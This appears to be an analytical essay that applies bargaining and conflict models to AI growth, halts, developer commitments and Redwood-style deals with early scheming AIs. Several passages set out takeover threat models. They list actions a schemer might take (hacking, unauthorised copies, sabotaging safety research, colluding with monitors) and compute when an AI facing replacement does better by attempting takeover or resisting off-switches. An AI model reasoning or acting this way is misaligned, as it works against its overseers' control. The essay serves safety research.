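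The yearly payments behind this table are even less reassuring. On the path that treats humans best, humans keep the whole flow for 16 years, because the AI side is content to wait for the strength it expects to have. They still keep 92 per cent just before the end of year 20. Then growth stops, the AI side has nothing more to wait for, and the humans' share falls to 52 per cent and stays there. The many good years would therefore be a poor guide to the terms that follow, and the most abrupt change would come when capability stopped rising, which is when many people might think they were safe.

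Humans could not avoid this by being generous early. If they handed over a tenth of the flow in year 3, the AI side could still demand its 48 per cent in year 21, because nothing would enforce a promise to take less.

Mohseni finds the same drift in a different model, where the two sides bargain over a single division of resources. The humans' agreed share never rises as the AI becomes less dependent on them, becomes more able to hurt them, or gains bargaining power. Whether humans end up with less than they had before AI depends on how much AI enlarges total resources.

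The drift might stop early if the AI side wanted only a limited amount. Powell's declining state is willing to appease a rival with limited aims, and Goldstein reports a related idea from Power Transition Theory, that a rising power content with the status quo has less reason to reopen its terms. Mohseni doubts we can count on AI to have limited goals, because almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources. He accepts that this premise could be false.

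His other suggestion is to build a device that commits AI to future terms. Those terms will depend on each side's bargaining power when they are set, so humans should want to settle them early. On the 20-year path, a permanent division could give humans up to 92 per cent of the flow if fixed in year 0, but no more than 52 per cent if fixed in year 20.

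## What changes when the growth itself is a choice?

Powell and Krainin treated the rise in power as given when they derived their growth limits, but rivals can often influence how strong each of them becomes. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) modelled war as a series of battles and found that the size of a power shift depends on the strategies the two sides choose. They argue that anyone who blames a war on a power shift must also explain why the two sides did not make the shift smaller.

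Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) compares two versions of the same negotiation, one in which the sides can divide only the benefits and one in which they can also bargain over weapons, troop positions and other sources of strength.

### When only the benefits are on the table

The game lasts two periods. In each, the sides divide a prize worth 1, and the rising side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the declining side refuses, they fight, and the winner keeps the whole prize for the rest of the game. Fighting costs each side a one-off amount c, instead of destroying a share of the prize. If the rising side's power is p in the first period and p′ in the second, war follows when

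p′ > [(1 + δ)p + (1 − δ)c]/δ,

where δ and c are the declining side's discount factor and cost.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.10 and c = 0.1, the limit is about 0.22. Suppose the AI side's power would rise to 0.50. If the human side fights at once, it can expect 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.61. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize today and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the second period, because the AI side will then offer no more than the human side could get by fighting. With the second period discounted, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36, so the human side fights at once.

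The cost of conflict, c, hardly matters here. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the limit only from 0.22 to 0.27. The AI side already subtracts that cost from its second-period offer, so the humans lose c whether they fight or not, and waiting only postpones the loss.

### When the sources of power are on the table too

Chadefaux then adds a stock of resources, such as weapons, that are useful only in a fight. A side's power in the next period rises smoothly with its current share of this stock, from 0 if it holds none to 1 if it holds all. An offer now covers both the prize and the resources. He proves that war never occurs in this version, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

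The proof works because the rising side can always make an offer that both sides prefer to war. It can leave the resources where they are and split today's prize according to the current odds. In the example, the AI side takes 0.10 today and the humans take 0.90. Since AI power stays at 0.10, the humans could still get 0.80 by fighting in the second period, so the AI side offers them 0.80 and keeps 0.20.

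| Path | Human side | AI side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at once | 1.61 | 0.09 | 1.70 |
| Wait while AI power rises to 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| Freeze AI power at 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 1.90 |

The AI side would get 0.54 if the humans let it grow. But they won't, so its alternative to freezing is the 0.09 it can expect after an attack. A freeze also needs less trust than a promise to take a small share later, because the AI side could break that promise once it was strong, and a freeze keeps it from becoming strong.

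This result depends partly on the game's setup, in which power changes only when the sides transfer resources to each other and never grows on its own. The claim that war never occurs, however large the shift in power, therefore assumes that the sides can cancel any growth by handing something over. The proof does not show whether real rivals can do this.

Chadefaux gives historical cases in which states limited their own power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of the navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the fleets of five powers and required them to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He suspects that many more cases left no record, because states quietly decide not to build what would alarm their neighbours. That is plausible, but it makes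 the theory hard to test, because any peace could be explained by quiet restraint and any war by restraint having required too great a sacrifice.

### What the sides cannot trade

Some kinds of strength are impossible to give up, such as an army's experience and morale or a company's knowledge of a training method. Chadefaux argues that these matter mostly when combined with material resources, so a side can still lower its power by giving up enough material. He suggests the formula power = M^a × I^(1 − a), where M stands for material capabilities and I for immaterial ones. For AI, M might be computing power and I the knowledge of how to use it. If the two count equally (a = 0.5), developers could offset a doubling of knowledge by halving computing power. If a is only 0.25, they would have to cut computing power to an eighth of its original level.

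Other sources of power come in lumps. For example, a state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not. If the rising side can only give up too much or too little, it must either make itself vulnerable or leave its rival unsatisfied. Fearon found that even very small lumps can cause war when one side already prefers fighting to the current division and the other is patient enough to refuse the smallest possible concession. An AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control may be such a lump, since half of that ability might be worth little.

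Disarming to reassure one rival also weakens a side against all its others, which Chadefaux shows can bring war back with three players.

The most awkward case for AI is probably one where the benefits are also sources of power. Territory, for example, gives people somewhere to live and also feeds armies. Fearon studied this case in a 1996 paper. In his game, one side proposes a division of territory in each period, the other accepts or fights, and the current division sets the odds of winning in the next period. The two sides never fight if the territory is divisible, the odds change smoothly with the division, and both sides discount the future equally, because the side making the demands can always find a slice small enough that its rival would rather lose it than go to war.

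This peace can still end with one side losing everything. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each slice it gives up is c(1 − δ)², where c is its cost of war. If δ = 0.95 and c equals the value of holding the whole territory for one period, each slice is a quarter of a percentage point. A side that began with 90 per cent would have nothing left after about 360 periods, without ever having had a good reason to fight.

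The outcome depends on how strongly the odds of winning a conflict respond to a change in holdings. In Fearon's model, the two sides usually settle near an even balance if the odds respond weakly, but the side that starts with less is nearly or completely eliminated if they respond strongly. Humans now hold nearly everything, so strongly responsive odds would favour them if AI gained power only through human concessions. But AI can also gain power through new training runs, which removes that protection.

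Chadefaux dropped Fearon's assumption that the two sides value the future equally, and found that war can then occur. No peaceful outcome exists if every first-period division, including its effect on the second period's odds, gives at least one side less than it could get by fighting. This happens when a small change in holdings shifts power a lot and the rising side is much less patient than the declining one.

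Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning now, that each loses 0.05 by fighting, and that the humans make the offers. The humans' chance of winning next period is the cube of the share they hold this period, so they need about 0.79 of the prize to keep even odds. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.95, the AI side will let the humans have about 0.68 now, and both sides prefer this to war. If the AI side's discount factor is only 0.1 while the humans' is still 0.95, the AI side will concede no more than about 0.58, which leaves the humans with a 19 per cent chance of winning next period. The humans can expect about 0.80 from this deal and 0.925 from fighting, so they fight. If both sides were equally impatient, they would keep the peace.

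An impatient party won't give up benefits today to protect an agreement tomorrow. Chadefaux warns that nobody can observe how patient a state is, and the same is true of AI systems. Mohseni counts patience among the advantages of a more capable AI, but a model that expects developers to replace it within a year with a successor whose goals it doesn't share has little reason to be patient. Conflict is most likely when such a model faces humans who care about the long run.

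### When the declining side controls the growth

In Chadefaux's game, the rising side has to offer to limit its own growth. AI developers, however, can halt an AI's growth without asking it, and bargain at the current level of power.

Suppose a halt uses up a share h of the flow of benefits in every period, for example through monitoring and lost sales. The two sides then have 1 − h to divide, compared with an expected total of 1 − d if they fight. So whenever h is smaller than d, both sides prefer some division under the halt to conflict. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.2, the humans can expect 0.72 per period from fighting and the AI side can expect 0.08. A halt that uses up 0.05 leaves 0.95 to divide, so the humans can get as much as 0.87 before the AI side would do better by fighting. The benefits of further growth don't enter this comparison, because a conflict would probably stop the growth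 as well.

If humans can halt growth and would lose less by halting than by fighting, a rational human side therefore has no reason to start a preventive conflict. It will also halt in many cases where Powell's declining state would have accepted worse terms. When growth would take AI power from 0.10 to 0.30, halting without any loss was better for humans unless the more capable AI enlarged the whole flow by at least 21 per cent. If halting loses humans 0.05, that threshold falls to about 14 per cent.

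So the likelier failure may be a halt to AI growth that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Mohseni finds that partly solving the alignment problem can make such halts more common. In his worked example, humans halt wastefully in most of the possible futures he considers when the AI gives no weight to human welfare. They do so in even more of them when the AI gives it moderate weight, because the present arrangement is better and so they have more to protect. These halts disappear only when the AI is almost perfectly aligned.

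### How a halt could fail

A halt preserves whatever balance of power exists when it takes effect, so a late halt leaves humans with much less power. Developers usually learn what a model can do after they have trained it. If the result alarms them, cancelling the next model does nothing about the one they already have.

Humans could delete an AI system, roll it back or confine it, but this would reduce the AI side's power instead of freezing it. A freeze leaves the AI side's prospects in a fight unchanged, so it has reason to accept any share worth more than what it expects to get by fighting. A reduction makes it the declining party, so it would need a credible promise from the humans. The LessWrong post *freeing thucydides* notes that when countries disarm, others can promise not to exploit their weakness, but nothing stops them from breaking that promise.

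Powell's one-step condition applies here with the two sides swapped. With d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, an AI side with power 0.50 would rather fight than accept a measure that cut its power below about 0.21, even if it kept everything the humans could not win by fighting. On the same terms, an AI side with power 0.10 would accept any reduction. Enforcing a halt may require an off-switch or tighter control, which would cut the AI side's power, and Goldstein expects AI systems to resist off-switches for this reason. An early halt is therefore less likely to meet resistance, and it leaves humans with more.

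The people who can halt the growth may not be the ones who most need it halted. Suppose the growth from 0.10 to 0.30 would enlarge the flow by 10 per cent. Humans as a whole would lose, since the most they could keep would fall from 0.92 to about 0.84. But a developer that collected a tenth of the extra output as revenue and bore a hundredth of the humans' loss would gain 0.01 and lose less than 0.001, so it would continue the growth.

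In an example Mohseni computed, a small group that controls what the AI depends on, such as computing, stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent of humans, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned much earlier to stay better off. The group that controls the computing may therefore feel the loss of human power last, though its members are best placed to stop it.

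A halt also becomes expensive if the dangerous capability is the useful one. Chadefaux's proof assumes resources that are worthless outside a conflict, but AI companies sell the capability that worries people. He doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and a developer might be just as unwilling to give up revenue. In the model, a halt stops being better than conflict once h exceeds d. If a developer could recover from a conflict by rolling back to last year's model, d might be only 0.05, and a halt that cost it a tenth of its income would look worse than conflict.

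One option is to restrict only the kinds of growth that matter in a conflict. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and four other countries founded in 1951, placed two industries essential to war under a common authority. Chadefaux points out that it did this without holding back the German economy, which the Versailles treaty had done. Goldstein's suggestion of limiting how far AI systems can work on improving AI is similar. This approach depends on separating the abilities that matter in a conflict from the rest, which may be difficult with AI, since a model that becomes better at writing software will probably also become better at attacking it.

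### Would a developer keep its promise?

A deal depends on how much power humans expect the AI side to gain in later years, so slow growth this year helps only if people believe it will stay slow. A developer that announces a limit on its pace still has its chips and researchers, and can drop the limit later.

The people managing the growth can also leave. Chadefaux notes that a government cannot guarantee that its successors will keep to a disarmament schedule, particularly if a military faction might come to power. Orders can also be reversed under the same government. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres along the whole German border to avoid provoking a war. General Joffre later reversed the order.

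A limit is more believable when undoing it is slow and visible. Withdrawn troops can march back within days, but a navy that has scrapped a battleship needs years to replace it. A promise to postpone a training run is like withdrawing troops, because the company could start the run next week and outsiders might not notice. A decision not to build a data centre is closer to scrapping a battleship, because reversing it would be slower and easier to see.

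Whether a developer has reason to keep its word depends on what a breach would gain and lose. Suppose that keeping the promise is worth B a year to it, through the trust of customers and regulators and the honest work of its models. Breaking it brings a one-off gain G, and others notice with probability q, in which case B ends for good. The promise enforces itself if

G < qδB/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95 and certain detection, a breach is worthwhile only if it gains more than 19 years of these benefits. If others notice only one breach in four, the threshold falls to about five years. If the managers also expect a 20 per cent chance each year of leaving the company, and don't care what happens after that, it falls to less than one year. A valuable new model could easily be worth more than that.

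The promise can be useful without being certain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not exploit a decisive advantage in AI. It concludes that this would be hard if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it. If they were less sure, partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive conflict.

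The calculation for pace gives a similar result. Suppose AI power is meant to rise from 0.10 to 0.60 over 20 years, with d = 0.2, and that breaking the promise to keep to this path means making the whole rise within a year. If a breach is possible only in the first year, a deal can last if the chance of a breach is at most a little over one in three. If a breach is equally likely in every year, a deal can last if the chance is at most about 6 per cent a year. These are the most favourable figures, since they let the humans keep everything the AI side couldn't win by fighting.

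A developer that expected to lose control of its own model and bear most of the damage would slow down without an inspector. A limit on growth needs an outside check when most of the damage would fall on other people or a breach is easy to hide. The High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community could monitor production and fine violators, though it had no physical means of enforcing the agreement. Chadefaux thinks the monitoring was still valuable because it gave early warning, and the terms were precise enough that any lasting violation would have to be deliberate. A limit on the size and date of training runs might be precise enough to monitor in this way, unlike a pledge to develop AI "responsibly".

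Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, each side wants peace so much that it cannot credibly threaten to keep fighting after a surprise attack, which makes the attack more tempting. A government that relies on a developer's models might similarly hesitate to shut the developer down for breaking a pace limit. Moderate fines that the government would collect are probably a better deterrent than a shutdown that nobody expects.

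Mohseni worries that any mechanism for holding AI to future terms must bind a party that may one day outthink its enforcer. A pace limit has an advantage because it binds a company, and governments already have inspectors and courts to enforce rules on companies. The advantage would shrink if the company came to rely on its AI systems to decide how fast to go.

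## Would slower growth make a misaligned AI more willing to keep a deal?

Limits on pace bind companies, but a deal with an AI also requires that the AI do better by keeping it. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris looked for AI systems that meet this condition in *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically.

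Under one proposal, a developer would pay a misaligned AI to reveal itself. The AI would demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security holes it knows about, and refrain from trying to take over the company. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees look after the AI's interests, and the AI could spend it on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

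The offer is meant for "early" systems, those with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant lasting control, whether directly or through a successor that shares their goals. An AI that had a good chance of taking over and could always use more resources would give up that chance only if the offer were enormous and it believed the offer would be honoured.

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood, roughly estimates what a deal might be worth to an AI in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025). Suppose humans sincerely offer half of all future resources. There may be only a 50 per cent chance that they follow through, and the AI may halve the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth an eighth of all future resources to the AI, so it might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success but not one with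 a 20 per cent chance.

A weak AI's help may be worth far more to humans than its own chance of taking over is worth to it. Suppose that, without its help, humans keep control with probability 0.49, a later AI with other goals takes over with probability 0.50, and the weak AI takes over with probability 0.01. If the weak AI's help cut the later AI's chance to 0.20, humans would keep control with probability 0.80. They could promise the weak AI a tenth of all resources and still expect a 0.72 share instead of 0.49. Even if the weak AI thought humans only half likely to keep the promise, it would expect a 0.04 share instead of 0.01.

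This depends on AI systems having different goals. Finnveden points out that if all of them acted together, and both they and humans valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last, one side's gain would be the other's loss. The two sides would then gain little from a deal beyond avoiding the damage of conflict.

### The current model as a declining party

Redwood Research lists what an early scheming AI might do instead of making a deal. It could try to seize control of the company by hacking, run unauthorised copies of itself, influence employees, or work with spies. More modestly, it could write insecure software, deliberately do poor safety research, or collude with a later model it is supposed to monitor. Most of these actions would only help a later AI take over, and the current model gains nothing from that unless the later AI also advances its goals.

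The Redwood researchers doubt that slower growth would usually make a misaligned AI more willing to keep a deal. Successors might have similar goals, but that wouldn't help a model that cares mainly about itself, and developers could make such similarity less likely by changing the training data between generations. A successor might reward its predecessor for helping, but the two cannot agree on terms before the successor exists. The current model might try to influence its successor's training, but it would have to secretly succeed at something its developers had failed to do openly.

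AIs as a group may be gaining power while the model in use today is losing it. More capable successors replace that model, and better monitoring weakens it even if no successor arrives. Losing power would normally be a reason to fight early, but a model this weak would almost certainly lose, so its best option may be to trade its help while that help is still valuable.

Further training may also change the model's goals, and judged by its present goals, that could be nearly as bad as defeat. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that such a model would weigh how fast its goals decay against how fast its chance of success improves. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent now and rises by 2 percentage points a year, while goal change reduces the value of a later victory at a continuous annual rate λ. The model's best time to act is then 1/λ − 0.5 years from now. At λ = 0.5, that is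 in 1.5 years, when its chance is 4 per cent. If slower development halves λ and changes nothing else, the best time is in 3.5 years, when its chance is 8 per cent. Here slower growth delays the attempt by two years but makes it more dangerous, unless humans use those years to strengthen their safeguards.

Some readers of the post replied that a model able to reason this way would probably consider trade, legal rights or persuasion before attempting a doomed takeover. Others doubted that the weakest systems able to attempt a takeover would be so rational about timing. Some of these systems might act early because they had misjudged their chances.

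### What slower growth does to the price

Saklakov's model, in which an AI weighs a steady reward under the risk of shutdown against a takeover, can show how much the timing of replacement matters. For a model that values only its own running, replacement amounts to shutdown, so let s be the chance of replacement at every step. Suppose also that takeover is no longer certain to succeed but does so with probability p (here the current model's own chance), that failure ends the rewards, and that an attempt loses the AI only one step's reward. The AI then does better by attempting takeover when

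p > (1 − δ)/(δ[1 − δ(1 − s)]).

| Chance of replacement per step (s) | Value of staying, in steps of reward | AI does better by attempting takeover if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 0.51 |

At δ = 0.99, a model that expects developers to replace it almost at once has reason to gamble on a 3 per cent chance of success, while one that expects to run for a hundred steps would turn down a 50 per cent chance. Slower replacement therefore helps a great deal with this kind of AI. But Saklakov notes that the analysis gets more complex if the AI's chances improve while it waits, and a model that stays in use for years may well gain wider access to computers and people.

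A model that cares about the future of the world, and not about running, would judge pace differently. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of taking over today, values all resources equally, and thinks humans are 50 per cent likely to keep their promise if they stay in control. These illustrative numbers describe two rates of growth:

- **Fast:** humans stay in control with probability 0.3 without the model's help and 0.6 with it. Developers will almost certainly replace the model within a year.
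- **Slow:** these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, because safety researchers have more time. Developers may leave the model in use for several years.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources the model needs if its own chance never rises and no successor shares its goals | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Share it needs if successors have a 1-in-10 chance of sharing its goals | 10% | 2.5% |
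| Share it needs if its own chance doubles every year in use, for three years | 3.3% | 20% |
| Most that humans would gain by offering | 50% | 12.5% |

In the top row, the model could expect 0.01 from acting now, so it needs a promise worth at least that much. Under fast growth, a promised share is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its face value, so the model needs a promised share of at least 0.01/0.3, or 3.3 per cent. Slow growth makes the promise worth more, since humans are more likely to be around to keep it. If its successors may share its goals, fast growth also gives the model a good reason to keep quiet and let them win.

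In the third row, slower growth makes the model less willing to keep the deal. Under slow growth, a model still in use after three years has an 8 per cent chance of taking over, while the promise is worth 0.4 of its face value, so it needs a fifth of all resources to keep the deal. Humans would give up more than they gained by offering that much. The model could accept less at the start and break the agreement later, which is the usual commitment problem when one party is growing stronger. Fast growth avoids this only by replacing the model before it becomes dangerous.

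So slowing the release of new models helps a deal only if safeguards improve at least as fast as the current model's access grows. Humans may still prefer slow growth even when it makes a deal impossible. In this example, they can expect 0.70 under slow growth without a deal, compared with at most 0.58 under fast growth with one.

A deal for a one-off disclosure avoids much of the problem with the third row. Once a model has shown that it is misaligned, developers can tighten their controls, and its chance of taking over should stop rising. The model can't take the disclosure back, so from then on it has to trust the humans to keep their side of the deal.

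Slow growth also leaves more time to find a suitable model and bargain with it. Suppose a model's chance of taking over triples with each generation, and a deal makes sense only while that chance is between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Below that range the model has little to offer, and above it the payment it would require rises quickly. Models stay in that range for about two generations. If a generation takes four months, developers have eight months to notice the misalignment, set up a foundation, and establish a record of paying. If it takes a year, they have two years.

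### Can pace be part of the price?

As part of a deal, a developer could promise not to replace a model for a while. In the adapted version of Saklakov's model, a system with a 10 per cent chance of replacement at each step gains from attempting takeover once its chance of success, p, exceeds 0.09. A guarantee of 20 more steps raises this threshold to 0.26, but the threshold falls as the guarantee runs out and is back to about 0.10 by the last step. A fixed retirement date is worse, because the threshold is just over 0.01 when one step is left.

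A pension, meaning reward that continues after the model is replaced, would work better. If the model could count on a fifth of its normal reward after replacement, the threshold would be 0.28, and it would still be about 0.21 on the last step before a fixed retirement date. One reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggested keeping a copy of every AI and running it from time to time. Another replied that a model trying to finish a task is no better off for having its copy stored, so this pension would suit only some systems.

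Neither promise requires slower growth, since a developer could keep an old model running beside a much stronger one. But a model that cares about the world would gain little from that if the stronger model ended up in control. Like many humans, such a model might value a real slowdown because it would lose if a later AI took over. Humans in general would then give up unusually little by offering slower growth, although the developer would lose revenue.

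The deal could also help bring about the slowdown. In the scenario that opens Redwood Research's proposal, company leaders and governments ignore calls to slow down because no major incident has occurred. A model that revealed its scheming would give them a reason to listen. Finnveden thinks the chance that such a confession would convince many people is perhaps only one in three, because it might look like another case of a chatbot behaving oddly.

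Offering a model the right to improve itself would be much riskier, because the deal would have to hold as the model gained power. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, Powell's condition rules out a deal once a system starting at p = 0.01 would exceed about 0.27 in the next generation. The AI would also choose the size of that step, so humans would give up the control over growth that puts them in a better position than a declining state.

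A misaligned AI might not want this right. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib questions the common assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. He explained in a forum comment, under the name petersalib, that an improved version might not share the original's goals and would then want to keep its new ones. On a Lawfare podcast, he concluded that if AI systems can recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, recursive self-improvement is somewhat less of a threat than the standard story suggests.

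An AI that doesn't know how to preserve its goals through training might accept a ban on self-improvement in return for very little, especially if the ban also covered its rivals. It could change its mind once it learned how. Alignment research might teach it, so a model that helps with that research may come to want back the right to improve itself.

### Would either side keep its word?

Once an AI has helped a developer, the developer has little reason to pay, and the AI cannot sue and has no legal right to property. Redwood's proposed foundation is partly a response to this, since the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company. The Redwood researchers also recommend paying the AI at once whenever it can immediately show that its behaviour has improved, which would build a record of kept promises.

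The Redwood researchers argue that fooling an early AI with a fake offer isn't enough to keep developers safe. Some people might think humans don't need to honour deals at all, because developers control what a model sees. On this view, developers who can make a model believe false things are safe anyway, and those who can't can make a real deal. The researchers reply that developers would also have to use their ability to deceive the early AI to get useful safety work or to stop the later, more dangerous AI. If the deception only kept the early AI from attempting takeover, it could make later systems harder to control. Finnveden adds that when a promise takes few resources to keep and the model is fairly good at spotting fakes, keeping the promise is probably easier than faking the evidence for it.

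The AI's side of the bargain is also hard to enforce. Developers can check some confessions immediately, but they may not be able to tell for years whether a model did its best on safety research. An agreement reached in one conversation may not affect how the model behaves in another. The Redwood researchers would prefer to address this by training the model on documents about the deal, though they say it is unclear how well this would work.

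The experimental evidence involves much lower stakes. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test of Claude 3 Opus by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads model welfare work at the AI company Anthropic, which made the model. They gave the model a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, it accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and they donated the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish. This suggests that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but the test involved no stronger successor and no growing chance of takeover, so it provides little evidence about the effect of slower growth.

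Confessing may also leave the AI worse off, even if the developer pays. Salib told Transformer that a model that admits to scheming gives its developers reason to modify it or hold it back, so the payment has to make up for that loss as well. Transformer raises the opposite worry, that a fixed price for evidence of past scheming could encourage a model to scheme and save the evidence to sell.

Finnveden roughly estimated that a company could reduce the risk of AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points by promising a tenth of its equity to AI systems. He assumed a 15 per cent chance that the promise would change an AI's decision to cooperate, then halved it because some other AI might have cooperated anyway. He thought cooperation would cut takeover risk by 17 percentage points in a scenario he considered 20 per cent likely. He then applied a further discount for cases where developers already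 know that an AI is scheming. He warns against taking the figures at face value, but they suggest that deals would be a modest supplement to other safety measures.

### Training AI to prefer a safe deal

All these prices would fall if AI systems disliked risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training them so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The paper recommends a utility of 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its dislike of risk. If takeover would succeed with probability p and the AI thinks humans will pay with probability c, the smallest payment that keeps the peace is

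ln[c/(c − p)]/α.

With α = 0.01, p = 0.50 and c = 0.51, this gives the paper's figure of about $394. That is roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be offered more than half the universe. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.94 million, which a company could afford for a very capable system.

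When the AI's chance of taking over (p) is 0.10, the payment needed to keep it in the deal is about $22, and this stays below $700 up to p = 0.509. Once p reaches 0.51, no payment is enough. Developers would therefore have to keep the AI's chance of taking over below its confidence that they will pay. Slower growth would help by giving them longer to earn that confidence, but a single large gain in capability could end the deal before they saw the required payment rise.

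The proposal assumes that developers can make an AI risk-averse even though they failed to control its other goals. The paper argues that this is easier than full alignment, because many degrees of risk aversion would work and developers can reward it accurately. But a scheming AI might act cautious in training for the same reason it acts helpful. Too much caution is also a problem, since an extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of getting $394.

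Some misaligned systems may want things that developers could easily provide. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests providing them so that an AI can concentrate on safety work that is hard to check. It presents this as a fallback, because developers would ideally slow down enough to avoid creating unintended motives.

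## How does a gain in capability turn into a chance of winning a conflict?

The speed limits worked out so far apply to power, the AI side's chance of winning a conflict. Developers don't control power directly. They decide how much computing goes into a training run and then test what the resulting model can do, so they need a way to translate a gain in capability into a gain in power. Economists do part of this with contest functions, which convert the strengths of two rivals into a chance that one of them wins, and which they use to study wars, lawsuits, strikes and elections.

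### Two contest functions

The best-known contest function, from the economist Gordon Tullock, depends on the ratio of the two sides' strengths. If the AI side has strength A and the human side has strength H, then

p = A^m/(A^m + H^m).

The number m sets how steep the curve is. At m = 1, an AI side with a third of the total strength wins a third of the time. At higher values of m, a small lead in strength raises the chance of winning by much more.

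Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a formula that depends on the difference between the strengths:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(H − A))),

where k sets the steepness. The table sets human strength at 1.

| AI strength | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 4 | Difference form, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
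| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

With m = 1, each doubling of AI strength adds between 13 and 17 percentage points of power. With m = 4, the doubling from a quarter to half of human strength adds about 5 points, and the next, from half to parity, adds 44. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, Powell's one-step condition allows a gain of about 27 points from half of human strength, so a deal would hold through the first of these doublings and break on the second.

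In the ratio form, each doubling of the AI side's strength multiplies its odds of winning, p/(1 − p), by 2^m, whatever its starting strength. When m = 4, that is a factor of 16. A doubling that moves the odds from 1:256 to 1:16 raises the AI side's chance of winning from about 0.4% to about 6%, so it would still very likely lose. The next doubling makes the odds even.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fighting on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective. Under that form, a side that puts nothing into the contest is certain to lose, however small its opponent's force. Under the difference form, it keeps a small chance of winning, 2 per cent in the table. He expected the difference form to fit struggles in which the loser can hide, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted. A conflict between people and AI could resemble either.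 An AI with undiscovered copies on servers would have a refuge, and so might people who live far from any network.

The form also affects whether two sides can live together without arming. Under the ratio form, a tiny force is certain to beat an unarmed rival, so each side has a reason to arm if the other doesn't. If the difference form holds and the curve is flat enough, a small force adds too little to the chance of winning to be worth building. Flat curves therefore help deals, because each gain in strength shifts power less and both sides have less reason to seek such gains.

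At the other extreme, Lanchester's equations of military combat make the stronger side certain to win. The ratio form approaches this result as m grows. In real battles, outcomes seem to change less abruptly with relative strength. Hirshleifer cites a study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War whose curves rose fastest near equal strength. The steepest point was slightly to one side of equality, which the study attributed to the better fighting quality of German units.

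### Strength on what scale?

*Contest Success Functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from basic assumptions. *New contest success functions* (2014) explains that the ratio form assumes that multiplying both sides' strengths by the same number does not change the odds, while the difference form assumes the same about adding a constant to both. Counting soldiers gives a natural scale for armies, but AI capability has no such scale. Evaluators might report computing power, the length of task a model can finish, or a rating like those of chess players, and a model that doubles on one of these scales may barely improve on another.

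The difference form applied to the logarithm of strength is the ratio form, with k in place of m. If evaluators replaced their measure of strength with its square, m would fall by half, even though the conflict had not changed. A steepness of 4 is therefore meaningful only if the report also states how strength is measured.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) runs into this problem. It expresses the danger as AI capability minus the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to control it, which looks much like Hirshleifer's difference. But it treats the formula only as notation, because the two quantities have no common scale. Putting each on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and the choice of scale would change both the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to grow.

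### What steepness does to a speed limit

Even without a scale, the formulas show that developers would need to find out m, because it affects how slowly AI strength must grow for a deal to survive. Suppose again that conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes and that payoffs lose about 5 per cent of their value for each year of delay. Suppose also that AI strength rises from a quarter of human strength to parity. If m = 1, power rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and a deal can survive if the rise takes at least a little over two years. If m = 4, power rises from 0.004 to 0.50, and the same gain in strength has to take at least 13.5 years.

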